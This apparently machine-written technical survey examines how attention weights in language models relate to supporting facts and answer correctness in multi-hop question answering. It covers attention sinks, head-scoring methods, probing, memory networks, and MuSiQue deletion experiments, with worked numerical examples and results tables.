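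$$\bar a^{\,l,h}_j = \frac{1}{T-j+1}\sum_{i=j}^{T} a^{l,h}_{ij}, \qquad \mathrm{Sink}^{\epsilon}_j = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\bar a^{\,l,h}_j > \epsilon\right]$$

*L* is the number of layers and *H* is the number of heads in each layer. The bold **1** equals 1 if a head meets the condition and 0 otherwise.

Oskin measured where the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B goes, using 102,400 positions in four novels. Sinks took 59.8% of it on average, and 84% in layer 2. Just over half of the rest went to the current token and the 64 before it. Only 18.4% of the rest, or about 7% of all attention, went to content words further back. Supporting facts are usually that far from the answer, so a raw share of 12% may be well above what a typical head gives to distant content. (A novel has no question to direct attention to particular passages, so the figures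 for question answering could differ.)

The usual explanation is that sinks let a head do nothing when no token is useful. A sink's value vector is typically close to zero, so putting most of the weight there adds almost nothing to the current token's vector. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) calls this an approximate "no-op", an instruction with no effect. Oskin's experiments support this explanation. Moving a head's sink weight onto the last 64 tokens damaged the model's predictions more than switching the head off did, in both layers tested.

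*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a rival explanation, in which the sink is a staging area where the model stores information and collects it later. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found that both kinds of sink exist. They trained one small model on a task that required it to leave some tokens unchanged, and it learned a sink with a value vector near zero. They trained another on a task that required it to add information from one token to all the others, and it learned a sink with a value vector of ordinary length. The two attention patterns look alike, so telling them apart requires examining the value vectors and the head's output.

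Fesser and colleagues also found both kinds in large pretrained models, but those were image models, in which every position can attend to every other. In a language model with a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so it cannot store anything about the documents that follow, whatever its value vector. A measure of attention to supporting facts can therefore safely leave it out. The case for leaving out later sinks, such as line breaks, is weaker because they could contain information from the text before them.

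The weight on a sink can also change with little effect on the answer. In models that process both images and text, some image tokens act as sinks. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that when one of these sinks is removed, its attention returns to the sink in the text rather than to the part of the image the question is about, and the answers stay nearly the same.

How much attention goes to sinks also depends on the model's design. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which adding a gate that can scale down a head's output cut average attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. With such a gate, a head can stay inactive without a sink. Models can also give each head an artificial sink, but in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) the first token still attracted substantial attention in several heads. If one model gives the supporting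 facts a higher raw share of attention than another does, the reason may therefore be only that less of its attention goes to sinks.

### Leaving out sinks and nearby tokens

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, remove the sinks before calculating the share. They began with an older score for heads that copy text. A head scores 1 at a given step if the token it attends to most is in the relevant passage and matches the next token the model generates. Otherwise it scores 0. This score works when the answer is a code hidden in a long document, but a head scores 0 if it attends to "Andrew Wood" while the model works out which band he sang in.

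For HotpotQA they therefore used a score that doesn't require copying. At generation step *t*, the score of head *h* is

$$S(h,t) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{facts}} a^{h,t}_i}{\sum_{j \notin \text{sink},\,\text{local}} a^{h,t}_j}$$

The score's numerator is the sum of the attention weights on all the supporting facts. The denominator is the sum of the weights on everything except the attention sinks and a fixed window of recent tokens. The window is excluded because many heads attend to nearby tokens whatever the task. Lin and colleagues calculate the score for each head and each generated token, so they can track how it changes as the model writes.

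The invented head now has a score of 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08), or 60%. This is a better measure of its preference between documents, but it no longer reflects how much weight the head puts on them in total. A head with 0.98 of its weight on the sink and the local window, 0.012 on the gold documents and 0.008 on the distractors also scores 60%, although it puts only a tenth as much weight on the documents.

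The result also depends on which tokens count as sinks or as local. Oskin's list of sinks includes line breaks and the first 64 positions. If the prompt begins with the documents, excluding those positions would remove the start of the first document, which could be a supporting fact. Excluding a wide local window could likewise remove part of a gold document near the end of the prompt.

### Weighting attention by value vectors

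Liu and colleagues take value vectors into account by measuring how much of a head's output comes from an entity's mentions in the text. For head *h*, question token *t* and entity *e*, with mentions at the positions *M*ₑ, their score is

$$s_h(t,e) = \frac{\left\lVert \sum_{j \in M_e} a_h(t,j)\, W_O^h v_h(j) \right\rVert}{\left\lVert \sum_{j} a_h(t,j)\, W_O^h v_h(j) \right\rVert}$$

The double bars mean the length of a vector. The matrix *W*ₒ converts the head's result into a form the model can add to the token's main vector. The numerator is the length of what the head adds because of the entity's mentions, and the denominator is the length of everything it adds. A sink with a value vector near zero barely affects either.

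Liu and colleagues take the highest score over all the words in the question, put the candidate entities' scores on a common scale, and average over eight heads. They chose the eight out of 1,152 by testing which heads best picked out the right entity in 600 questions. They generated these questions automatically from the evaluation passages, without using the datasets' labels.

For the invented head, suppose that after this conversion the value vectors of the gold documents have length 0.5, those of the distractors have length 2.0, and all point the same way. The gold documents then contribute 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06 and the distractors contribute 0.08 × 2.0 = 0.16. Of what the head takes from the documents, only 27% comes from the gold ones. A head that seemed to favour the supporting facts turns out to add mostly information from distractors. (The full formula also counts the local window. If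 its vectors had length 1.0 and pointed the same way, the gold share would be 14%.)

Output shares can add up to more than 100% when the vectors point in different directions. If the gold and distractor vectors pointed in opposite directions, they would partly cancel and leave an output of length 0.10. The gold share would then be 60% and the distractor share 160%. The score is therefore better for ranking entities than for dividing credit between them.

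### Scoring heads by their effect on the answer

A head can add a long vector that has nothing to do with the answer. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, measure how far a head pushes the model toward the correct answer. A logit is the number that a model gives to each token in its vocabulary before converting these numbers into probabilities. The model calculates the logit of token *y* as the dot product of its final vector and a learned vector *u* for that token. The direct contribution of source token *j*, through one head at step *t*, is therefore

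$$\phi_{t,j} = a_{tj}\; u_y \cdot W_O v_j$$

Gema and colleagues give an example in which the answer to a question is "Yuki" and the clue in the text is the Eiffel Tower. One head puts 0.30 of its attention on the clue, but its output is at right angles to the direction for "Yuki", so it adds nothing to the logit of "Yuki". Another head puts only 0.08 of its attention on the clue but raises that logit by 1.3. Ranking the heads by attention alone would put the first above the second, even though only the second contributes to the answer.

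To find heads that draw the answer specifically from the relevant passage, they add up the contributions from its tokens and subtract what a stretch of ordinary text of the same length would contribute:

$$\Phi_t = \sum_{j \in \text{passage}} \phi_{t,j} \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j \notin \text{passage}} \phi_{t,j}$$

Here *n* is the length of the passage and *N* the length of the whole text. In their example, a 12-token passage in a text of 3,000 tokens contributes 4.7. The other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total, or 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the difference is about 4.5. The head's final score is this difference averaged over all steps at which the model produced a correct answer token.

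If each unit of the invented head's output raised the correct answer's logit by 10, the gold documents would add 0.6 and the distractors 1.6. Adjusting for length, with 2 gold documents and 18 distractors, reduces the distractors' contribution to 0.18. The head's score would then be 0.42, ignoring tokens outside the documents. If its output lowered the answer's logit instead, the score would be negative, even with the same attention weights.

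Gema and colleagues tested the score by disabling heads in six models. On a benchmark where the question and the relevant passage share few words, Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 with all its heads working and 0 with the 50 highest-ranked heads disabled. It scored 0.292 when the 50 heads were chosen by the older copying score instead, and 0.148 when they were chosen by the same formula with raw attention weights in place of logit contributions. In Gemma-3-27B, however, disabling the top 20 heads by raw attention lowered performance more than disabling the top 20 by logit contribution.

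For multi-hop questions, the score's main drawback is that it measures only a head's direct effect on the answer. Suppose a middle-layer head brings the name "Andrew Wood" to the words "member who died" in the question. Later heads may depend on that name to find Malfunkshun, but the first head does not directly make "Malfunkshun" more likely, so it would score close to zero. The heads that Liu and colleagues selected for identifying bridge entities are all in layers 18 to 22 of a 36-layer model. The strongest groups of heads that Gema and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B, which also has 36 layers, are in layers 29 to 34. The models and tasks differ, but the gap is consistent with some heads finding the bridge entity and others producing the answer.

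The score also uses only examples that the model answered correctly, so it cannot show how attention differs between right and wrong answers.

| Score | Reading token | Heads | Treatment of sinks | Treatment of hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC score | Answer tokens, averaged | All heads in a layer, averaged | Included | One score per document |
| Share without sinks | Each generated token | One score per head | Removed | All supporting facts added together |
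| Output share | Question words, maximum | Eight selected heads, averaged | Little effect if the value vector is near zero | One score per entity |
| Logit contribution | Steps that produce the correct answer | One score per head | Little effect if the value vector is near zero | One relevant passage |

### When a total hides a missing hop

The invented head puts 0.12 of its weight on the gold documents, but that total doesn't show how the weight is split between them. The head could put 0.06 on each of two documents, or 0.12 on the last-hop document and nothing on the first. Either way, its raw share is 12%, and its share excluding the sink and local window is 60%. A model that found only the passage with the answer could therefore score as well as one that attended to both facts.

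Reporting each hop separately solves this problem, and so does using the lowest hop score, which is 0.06 in one case and 0 in the other. But averaging each hop's score over questions can bring the problem back. If a model attends only to the first document on half of the questions and only to the second on the other half, the averages will make it look as if the model attends to both on each question.

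A model may still have used a hop that scores zero. Allchin trained five small transformers to follow a chain of three records among 32. The question names the first record, which points to the second, which points to the third, which contains the answer. Four of the five models learned to do this almost perfectly. Allchin then trained a separate program to imitate one of these models' attention at the answer position and keep only three records. It always kept the first and last records of the chain and never the middle one. With only those three records, the model's accuracy fell to 37%, compared with 99% when a program trained on the correct chains chose the records.

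The model needed the middle record, so it must have used that record somewhere other than the answer position. According to Allchin, the model follows the pointers in earlier layers and at earlier tokens. But adding up attention over all positions worked no better than choosing records at random, because most attention goes to neighbouring tokens. Tracing the strongest path of attention weights backward from the answer through the layers was 90% to 99% accurate, but it did not recover the chain in the larger pretrained models.

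### Looking for supporting facts in hidden states

Researchers can also examine a model's hidden states, the vectors it produces at each layer, instead of its attention weights. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something from these vectors. In *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019) used probes to test whether BERT's hidden states distinguish supporting facts from other sentences. They trained BERT on question answering and ran it on a question and its context. For each layer, they then used a probe to predict from a sentence's vectors whether that sentence was a supporting fact.

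The probes did better in later layers for bAbI and for SQuAD, a dataset of mostly single-hop questions. They never reached high accuracy for HotpotQA, and training BERT on it made little difference. Van Aken and colleagues also warn that in the first five layers the HotpotQA probe gave every sentence the same, more common label. It still got a decent score, so a probe's score means little unless it is compared with the score from always choosing the more common label.

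A successful probe shows that a layer's vectors contain enough information to identify the supporting facts, but the model may never use that information. The probe's success might also come partly from its own training, for example if it learns which sentences resemble the question. An attention weight is part of the model's own computation, but it does not show what information moves between the tokens it connects. Neither method can establish on its own that the model used one fact to find another.

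Plots of the hidden states suggest where this might happen. In one bAbI example, the question is what Emily is afraid of, and the supporting facts are that Emily is a wolf and that wolves are afraid of cats. In BERT's middle layers, the vectors for "Emily" and "wolf" moved close together. Later, the vectors for the question moved close to "Wolves are afraid of cats" but not to "Emily is a wolf". The model may have already used the fact about Emily by then. If so, a measurement taken only in the later layers would miss it. But this is a single example, and vectors can be close together for other reasons.

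## Attention and answer correctness

Attention is easiest to compare with supporting-fact labels in an end-to-end memory network, a design that predates the transformer. The network stores each sentence of a story as one item and gives each item one attention weight at each hop. With ten sentences and two hops, there are only 20 weights to look at. As Kim and colleagues describe it, hop *k* consists of three steps:

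$$p_k(i) = \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot q_k)}{\sum_j \exp(x_j \cdot q_k)}, \qquad c_k = \sum_i p_k(i)\, o_i, \qquad q_{k+1} = q_k + c_k$$

The first query, *q*₁, is a vector that represents the question. The network compares it with a vector *x* for each sentence, and the softmax turns the results into weights. The network then uses these weights to average a second set of sentence vectors, *o*, and adds the average to the query. If the question is "Where is the football?", a network that works as intended first puts most of its weight on the sentence in which John picks up the football. That sentence's *o* vector adds information about John to the query, so the second hop can find the sentence that gives his location.

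Kim and colleagues measured how often the most likely sequence of facts according to the attention weights exactly matched the labelled sequence. They also tested two models of their own that assign probabilities to whole sequences of facts. The "linked" model takes into account how well consecutive facts match each other, while the "unlinked" one compares each fact only with the question. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers, then the percentage of exact sequence matches.

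| bAbI task | Memory network | Linked model | Unlinked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, two supporting facts | 87.3 / 46.8 | 84.7 / 81.8 | 43.5 / 22.3 |
| 3, three supporting facts | 52.6 / 1.4 | 40.5 / 0.1 | 28.2 / 0.0 |
| 15, basic deduction | 100.0 / 59.3 | 100.0 / 89.5 | 100.0 / 51.4 |

On task 3, the memory network answered more than half of the questions correctly but almost never selected the right sequence. On task 2, the linked model selected the right sequence far more often than the memory network did, yet answered slightly fewer questions correctly. (The two figures in a cell come from different sets of runs. The answer score is from the best of 20 training runs, chosen on held-out questions, and the fact score is an average over the ten best runs.)

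The fact score ignores how the rest of the weight is distributed. A network that puts 0.40 on the wrong sentence and 0.35 on the right one gets no credit, although it draws on both. Conversely, in one example with nine facts and three hops, the linked model got credit for a sequence to which it gave a probability of only 5.6%, while the next most likely sequence had 3.6%.

The comparison between the linked and unlinked models is better evidence that connecting facts helps. The models differ only in one term, the match between consecutive facts. Removing that term reduced correct answers on task 2 from 84.7% to 43.5%, but made no difference to the answers on task 15.

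An extra hop of attention also doesn't necessarily add a step of reasoning. The model in Weissenborn's *Separating Answers from Queries for Neural Reading Comprehension* (2016) searched a CNN news article four times, updating its query each time, to fill in a name missing from a summary of the article. In 64% of 1,000 sampled cases, it had the right name after the first search and kept it. Later searches corrected a wrong name in 8.4% of cases and replaced a right one in 2.7%.

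In an example from a children's book, Weissenborn's model answered correctly although none of its searches had put a high weight on the answer. When Weissenborn cut the direct path from the question to the answer, the model switched to "people", which had received more attention. The right answer had evidently come from the wording of the question.

### Finding the second fact without the first

Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov (2021) applied repeated attention to much longer texts in *Iterative Hierarchical Attention for Answering Complex Questions over Long Documents*. Their system, DocHopper, compares a question vector with every paragraph and sentence, selects the best match, combines it with the question vector and searches again. They lengthened the HotpotQA contexts to about 10,000 tokens on average by replacing the opening paragraphs with the first 2,048 tokens of each of the ten Wikipedia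 pages.

Sun and colleagues also used the supporting-fact labels to train DocHopper's attention, so it is unsurprising that the attention often falls on those facts. To test whether DocHopper needs the first fact to find the second, they trained it to find the second supporting fact of bridge questions in one step, directly from the question. It succeeded 71.7% of the time, only 3.6 percentage points less often than with the full multi-hop process.

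Sun and colleagues attribute this to the overlap in wording between questions and texts. One of their examples asks which gulf is north of the Somalian city with 550,000 residents. The intended first step is to identify the city by its population, but a sentence about a gulf north of a Somali city matches the question well even without that step.

Removing the update that passes information from one search to the next lowered the share of questions for which DocHopper found both supporting facts from 64.7% to 56.5%. DocHopper can still find most of these pairs of facts by looking for each one separately.

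Other datasets gave different results. HybridQA questions require both a table and the text linked from its cells. On these questions, DocHopper chose a sentence containing the answer in 34.2% of cases with one step of attention over sentences and 46.4% with two. On QASPER, which has questions about research papers, the second step made almost no difference (36.8% with one step and 36.1% with two).

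### Peak attention on MuSiQue

In transformers, the most detailed comparison of attention and correctness on multi-hop questions comes from Huang and colleagues. They used the 2,417 answerable validation questions in MuSiQue. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion, and five Flan-T5 models with 80 million to 11 billion. They ran the Qwen and Llama models in four setups:

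| Setup | How the model answers | Accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Immediately, without further training | 28.59% |
| Chain of thought | After writing out its reasoning | 36.24% |
| Fine-tuned | Immediately, after training on MuSiQue | 58.05% |
| Fine-tuned, bidirectional | As above, but tokens in the prompt can also attend to later ones | 62.96% |

They also examined attention in Qwen2.5 7B in the three setups without chain of thought. They used the IC score, which measures the attention from the answer tokens to one document. When the model answered correctly, the last-hop document had the highest score. When it answered incorrectly, the gap between the last-hop document and the other gold documents was smaller. For incorrect answers in the answer-only setup, the highest-scoring distractor received almost as much attention as the gold documents.

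To see how attention varies for the same question, Huang and colleagues shuffled each question's documents 20 times and had the model answer each time in the answer-only setup. The median peak IC scores mentioned earlier, 2.22 for correct answers and 1.72 for incorrect ones, come from these runs.

The medians are above 1 because the scores are sums over all layers, according to the axis label on the plot of these results. Qwen2.5 7B has 28 layers, so the most attended document typically received an average of about 7.9% of the attention per layer when the answer was right and 6.1% when it was wrong. The difference is consistent, but most of the attention went elsewhere in both cases.

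For each question, Huang and colleagues then chose the answer from the document order with the highest peak. This raised accuracy from 28.6% with the original order to 33.7%. When they ranked each question's 20 orders by peak, accuracy fell steadily down the ranking, and answers from the top-ranked orders were correct almost twice as often as those from the bottom-ranked ones.

A repeat of the experiment on 2WikiMultiHopQA used ten shuffles per question. On 5,234 questions that chain two facts, accuracy averaged 42.14% over all shuffles and 49.29% over those with the highest peak attention. On 1,549 questions whose wording leaves the link implicit, such as those about a grandfather, the figures were 14.96% and 19.43%. Peak attention is therefore a useful signal of correctness on more than one dataset.

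### Removing the first-hop document

Huang and colleagues also deleted the first-hop document to test whether the models were reasoning over several documents or guessing. A model that does not connect the documents should answer a two-hop question as well as before and attend as much to the last-hop document.

However, a model might have learned the deleted fact during training. Huang and colleagues therefore asked each model the first-hop question without documents and separated the questions it answered correctly from the rest. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the deletion. All rows are for Qwen2.5 7B except those for Flan-T5 XL, which has 3 billion parameters.

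| First fact | Setup | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Answer only | 26.0 → 20.8 | 28.6 → 29.1 | 29.7 → 28.8 |
| Unknown | Chain of thought | 40.3 → 14.8 | 38.5 → 27.1 | 24.3 → 24.3 |
| Unknown | Fine-tuned | 63.9 → 36.2 | 57.7 → 54.4 | 56.2 → 57.2 |
| Unknown | Fine-tuned, bidirectional | 70.9 → 37.7 | 57.0 → 55.7 | 64.9 → 61.7 |
| Unknown | Flan-T5 XL | 53.8 → 39.1 | 41.3 → 39.7 | 40.1 → 40.1 |
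| Known | Answer only | 33.6 → 33.3 | 30.8 → 29.0 | 22.8 → 22.8 |
| Known | Chain of thought | 40.2 → 30.0 | 30.8 → 39.7 | 20.7 → 23.9 |
| Known | Fine-tuned | 57.5 → 52.2 | 40.7 → 41.6 | 54.3 → 54.3 |
| Known | Fine-tuned, bidirectional | 62.1 → 52.2 | 39.7 → 38.3 | 75.0 → 78.3 |
| Known | Flan-T5 XL | 51.1 → 46.8 | 36.6 → 53.7 | 39.3 → 42.9 |

The two-hop results are partial evidence of connected reasoning. The fine-tuned model lost 27.7 points when it could not recall the deleted fact, but only 5.3 when it could. A model that uses the first fact to find the answer would behave like this, because it can recall the fact when the document is missing. The chain-of-thought setup depended most on the document in relative terms, losing almost two thirds of its accuracy on questions where it could not recall the fact.

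The answer-only setup lost 5.2 of its 26.0 points. Memory of the complete answer is unlikely to explain most of the remaining 20.8 points, because Qwen2.5 7B answered only 8.32% of MuSiQue questions correctly without any documents. A model that mostly guesses from the last-hop document would produce this result. All the shuffling experiments used the answer-only setup, so peak attention predicted correct answers in the setup where accuracy depended least on the first document.

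On questions with three or four hops, the deletion usually changed little. This may be because a model can start partway along the chain. In the Billy Giles question, for example, deleting the document about his death leaves the two documents that lead from Belfast to the pound sterling. A model can follow these two without using any information about Giles, and so connect only some of the facts.

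Some of the odder changes involve few questions. The rise from 36.6% to 53.7% for Flan-T5 XL matches an increase from 15 to 22 right answers out of 41. The four-hop figures for Qwen2.5 7B when it knew the first fact all fit a group of 92 questions, so the rise from 75.0% to 78.3% would be three more right answers.

Deleting the first-hop document barely changed the attention to the last-hop document. The effect was largest for two-hop questions, and for longer chains the scores of the remaining documents were nearly the same as before. A disconnected reader should show the same pattern, but the model was not necessarily one. In the fine-tuned setup, accuracy on two-hop questions fell sharply while attention to the last-hop document hardly changed, so the answers must have depended on the first document in some way that this attention did not reflect.

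The Mother Love Bone example suggests how this can happen. The last-hop paragraph names Malfunkshun, the correct answer, but also mentions Pearl Jam. A model that lacks the other paragraph might pick Pearl Jam while attending to the same paragraph as a model that answers correctly. The IC score would not distinguish the two models because it adds up attention over the whole paragraph.

The experiment also had no comparison in which a distractor was removed instead of the bridge. Removing the bridge could therefore have slightly reduced attention to the last-hop document without this being noticed, because the attention freed by the deletion offset the drop.

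### Copying, position and difficulty

The simplest explanation for the peak is copying. A model that copies "Malfunkshun" from the last-hop document will tend to attend to that document as it writes the name, regardless of how it selected the name. If no candidate answer stands out, its attention is likely to be more spread out. A high peak may therefore indicate only that the model selected one document.

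In HotpotQA, a model could attend to both gold paragraphs simply because it is copying an answer that appears in each. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) reports that exactly one of the two gold paragraphs contains the answer for 502 of 700 questions. It also reports that 58% of all the gold paragraphs contain the answer, which implies that about 155 questions have it in both. Attention to a gold document that lacks the answer is harder to explain by copying, but Huang and colleagues found that right and wrong answers differed most clearly in attention to the last-hop document.

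Document position makes the results of the shuffling experiment harder to interpret. Shuffling keeps the question and documents the same but changes the position of the last-hop document. Huang and colleagues found that the order with the highest attention peak usually had this document near the end of the context. The last document tends to attract attention even when it is a distractor, and models also answer better when the gold documents are at the end. Choosing the order with the highest peak therefore partly means choosing one that makes the question easier.

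Placing the last-hop document late might improve the answer because the model then attends to it more, or it might raise attention and accuracy separately. A partial test, which the paper does not include, would be to compare only shuffles with this document in the same position. If higher attention peaks still went with correct answers, the document's position could not be the whole explanation.

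Position also affects a result that might otherwise look like a sign of connected reasoning. Huang and colleagues put the gold documents in the order of the chain, with the last-hop document at the end of the context. When the gold documents were next to each other, attention decreased from the last hop back to the first. When five distractors separated each pair, the first-hop document received the most attention after the last-hop one. They suggest that later documents absorb information from earlier ones when they are close together, and that over longer distances the model has to attend to the first document again.

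That is plausible, but with 20 documents and four hops, this spacing puts the gold documents in positions 2, 8, 14 and 20. The first-hop document is almost at the start, and language models tend to favour documents near either end of the context over those in the middle. The document's position alone could explain the extra attention.

Question difficulty can distort the two medians. Suppose half of the questions are easy, with a peak of 2.4 and a 50% chance of a correct answer on every run, and half are hard, with a peak of 1.6 and a 10% chance. Five sixths of the correct answers would come from easy questions, and almost two thirds of the wrong ones from hard questions. The median peak would be 2.4 for correct answers and 1.6 for wrong ones, even though the peak does not predict which runs of a given question succeed. However, difficulty cannot explain the gain from choosing among shuffles,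 because the choice is between answers to the same question.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports that attention to the evidence accounted for much more of the loss in performance than context length did, even though a longer context spreads attention more thinly and gives a model more chances to go wrong. The paper covers 126,473 trials in which models had to retrieve a piece of evidence from a text. It uses the logarithm of 1/*a*, where *a* is the share of attention on the evidence, so that each halving of attention counts equally. Depending on the model, this measure accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in how much performance suffered, while the logarithm of the context's length accounted for only 2% to 8%.

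Most of that predictive power came from texts with competing information. In contexts without conflicts, where models already did well, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variation. With competing filler, the share of attention on the evidence fell from 0.51–0.77 to 0.17–0.31. Models could lose about half of their attention to the evidence with little harm, but beyond that point they failed abruptly.

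This suggests that context length alone does not explain the link between attention and correctness. MuSiQue also has many competing passages, so the link may work similarly there. But the correlation is this strong on a retrieval task that doesn't require connecting two facts, which is a reason not to treat it as a sign of multi-hop reasoning.

### When wrong answers get more attention

More attention to the relevant text can also accompany wrong answers. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes whether or not X is true. For the 500 false claims, they measured the share of attention from the prompt's last token to the two mentions of X, averaged over all heads and layers.

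This share was higher on wrong answers than on right ones in all ten models, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. Because longer claims take up more attention, Nguyen and Salim also fitted a regression for each model that predicted the share from whether the answer was wrong and how many tokens the claim had. For claims of equal length, the estimated share was still higher on wrong answers in all ten models, and the difference was significant in the same nine. The table gives results for five of the models.

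| Model | Attention to the claim, right answers | Attention to the claim, wrong answers | Difference at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 3.8% | 7.1% | 2.9 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.5% | 2.4% | 0.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.6 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.0 points (not significant) |

In many responses, the model's written reasoning shows that it checked whether the claim was true instead of answering the question about the user's belief. On false claims, these responses were correct 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the others. The extra attention to the claim may therefore come from this checking. When Nguyen and Salim reduced this attention while the model was answering, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy across true and false claims rose from 73.9% to 82.4%, but none of the other models clearly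 improved.

The task has only one step and no distractors, so its results do not contradict those on MuSiQue. But they show that more attention to the text a question is about does not always mean a better answer. The answer also depends on how the model uses that text, which the share of attention does not measure.

Models that take in sound or images show a similar pattern. *TRACE* (2026) uses attribution, an estimate of how much each part of a recording affects the answer, rather than attention weights. In the five audio models it covers, 66.6% to 72.5% of wrong answers were still based on the right sound. In two of them, the right sound had a higher attribution on wrong answers than on correct ones (0.367 against 0.307, and 0.364 against 0.324). *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that the deeper layers of vision-language models attend more to the relevant part of an image than to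 the rest, even when the answer is wrong.

*Mind's Eye* (2026) found a correlation of 0.34 on visual puzzles between attention to the correct option and a correct answer. But even in the quarter of cases with the most attention to the correct option, models were right only 35.7% of the time, while people scored over 80%. The paper concludes that attention is "necessary but insufficient". The data show that it is insufficient, but not that it is necessary, because a correlation cannot show that a model would have failed without the attention.

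The models in *Mind's Eye* attended far more to the correct option than to the others when they answered correctly, but about equally to the chosen and correct options when they answered incorrectly. Huang and colleagues similarly saw smaller gaps in attention between documents when answers were wrong. In both cases, a large gap may indicate that the model has settled on an answer, which would make it useful as a measure of confidence.

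### Ranking answers by likely correctness

The peak IC score is still useful as a measure of confidence. When a model's answer changes with the order of the documents, the score helps to pick the best answer. On MuSiQue, choosing answers this way improved Qwen2.5 7B's results by about five points. But the method requires 20 runs per question and access to the model's attention weights, and Huang and colleagues do not compare it with simpler methods, such as taking the most common of the 20 answers.

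The score is much less useful for deciding whether to trust a single answer. Even when Huang and colleagues selected the highest peak out of 20 for each question, 66.3% of the answers were wrong. A peak also describes only one document. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* reports that accuracy falls to the level of the least visible piece of evidence, so on a multi-hop question, very low attention to one gold document may predict a wrong answer better than high attention to another predicts a correct one. However, a user with a new question does not know which documents are gold, and so cannot tell whether one was neglected.

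Anyone who wants to rank answers by attention should first test the method on questions of the same type with known answers. On Nguyen and Salim's task, treating high attention to the claim as a sign of reliability would favour wrong answers in nine of the ten models.

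## Finding the facts and ordering the steps

A model that connects "Apple" to Andrew Wood and then Wood to Malfunkshun has to take those steps in order, but the total attention on the two paragraphs doesn't show the order. In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore asked separately whether one can tell from the attention weights which statements the answer needs, and whether one can tell from the same weights where each of those statements belongs in the reasoning. This early work applied their method, MechanisticProbe, to GPT-2 (2019) and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA (2023), both far weaker than today's models.

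GPT-2 had to find the *k*-th smallest number in a list of 16. LLaMA answered multiple-choice science questions from the ARC dataset and true-or-false questions from ProofWriter, which are based on short facts and rules. For example, a ProofWriter question might be whether Erin is rough, given the fact "Erin is cold" and the rule "If someone is cold then they are rough" among many irrelevant statements. Hou and colleagues represent the reasoning as a tree, with the fact at height 0 and the rule that applies to it at height 1.

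### From attention weights to two scores

For LLaMA, Hou and colleagues reduce the attention to one number per statement and layer:

1. For each head and each token of the statement, take the largest weight that any token of the question puts on it.
2. Average over the heads in the layer.
3. Average over the tokens of the statement.

Because of the last step, long statements have no built-in advantage, unlike in the IC score. Hou and colleagues also drop the layers whose attention LLaMA doesn't need for the task. For ProofWriter with four worked examples in the prompt (the "4-shot" setting), they drop 13 of the 32 layers, which leaves 19 numbers for each statement. For GPT-2, where each number in the input list is a single token, they average the heads' weights at the last token.

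They decided against adding up attention through the layers, because in a deep model with a causal mask the first token would swamp the rest. If every token gives the first token at least a share ε of its attention in each of *L* layers, the first token's share of the accumulated attention is at least

$$1-(1-\epsilon)^L$$

With a share of 0.1 and 32 layers, that is already 97%.

A nearest-neighbour classifier then labels each statement as useful or useless. It finds the eight statements with the most similar lists of numbers and takes a vote of their labels, giving closer statements more weight. A second classifier, given only the useful statements, predicts their heights in the same way. Hou and colleagues chose this method because it has little capacity to learn the reasoning task itself, so a good result should reflect information in the attention.

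They measure both classifiers by macro F1, which gives each label equal weight. If 2 of 24 statements are useful, labelling everything useless is right 92% of the time but has a macro F1 of only about 48. Finally, they compare the result with that of a randomly initialised model, which has the same design but no training:

$$S = \frac{F_{\text{model}} - F_{\text{random}}}{1 - F_{\text{random}}}$$

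A score of 0 means the trained model's attention is no more informative than the untrained model's, and a score of 1 means the classifier makes no mistakes. The paper writes S_P1 for the score on useful statements and S_P2 for the score on heights, but "selection score" and "ordering score" are easier to remember.

### High accuracy with a low selection score

The table shows the results on ProofWriter in percent. The fine-tuned model is LLaMA with its attention parameters trained further on the task. It answered every question correctly, regardless of the number of statements.

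| Statements | Accuracy, 4-shot | Selection, 4-shot | Selection, fine-tuned | Ordering, 4-shot | Ordering, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.1 | 44.8 | 48.1 | 93.3 | 96.2 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 27.4 | 40.1 | 83.8 | 96.4 |
| 12 | 90.5 | 26.2 | 32.7 | 77.6 | 93.5 |
| 16 | 89.6 | 17.2 | 21.1 | 77.9 | 89.3 |
| 20 | 88.4 | 11.1 | 15.8 | 80.0 | 94.1 |
| 24 | 86.1 | 9.4 | 17.3 | 80.3 | 94.4 |

With 24 statements, the fine-tuned model's selection score was only 17.3. Before the correction, its macro F1 was 57.3, against 48.4 for the untrained model. The fine-tuned model made no mistakes, but a researcher who looked only at the selection score might conclude that it had hardly found the relevant statements.

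Part of the decline probably comes from the classifier. As the number of useless statements grows, they make up a larger share of every statement's neighbours and tend to win the vote, even if the attention is as informative as before. Averaging the attention heads can also hide a head that picks out the right fact. The fact and the rule may also interact at their own tokens, which the probe would miss because it covers only attention from the question.

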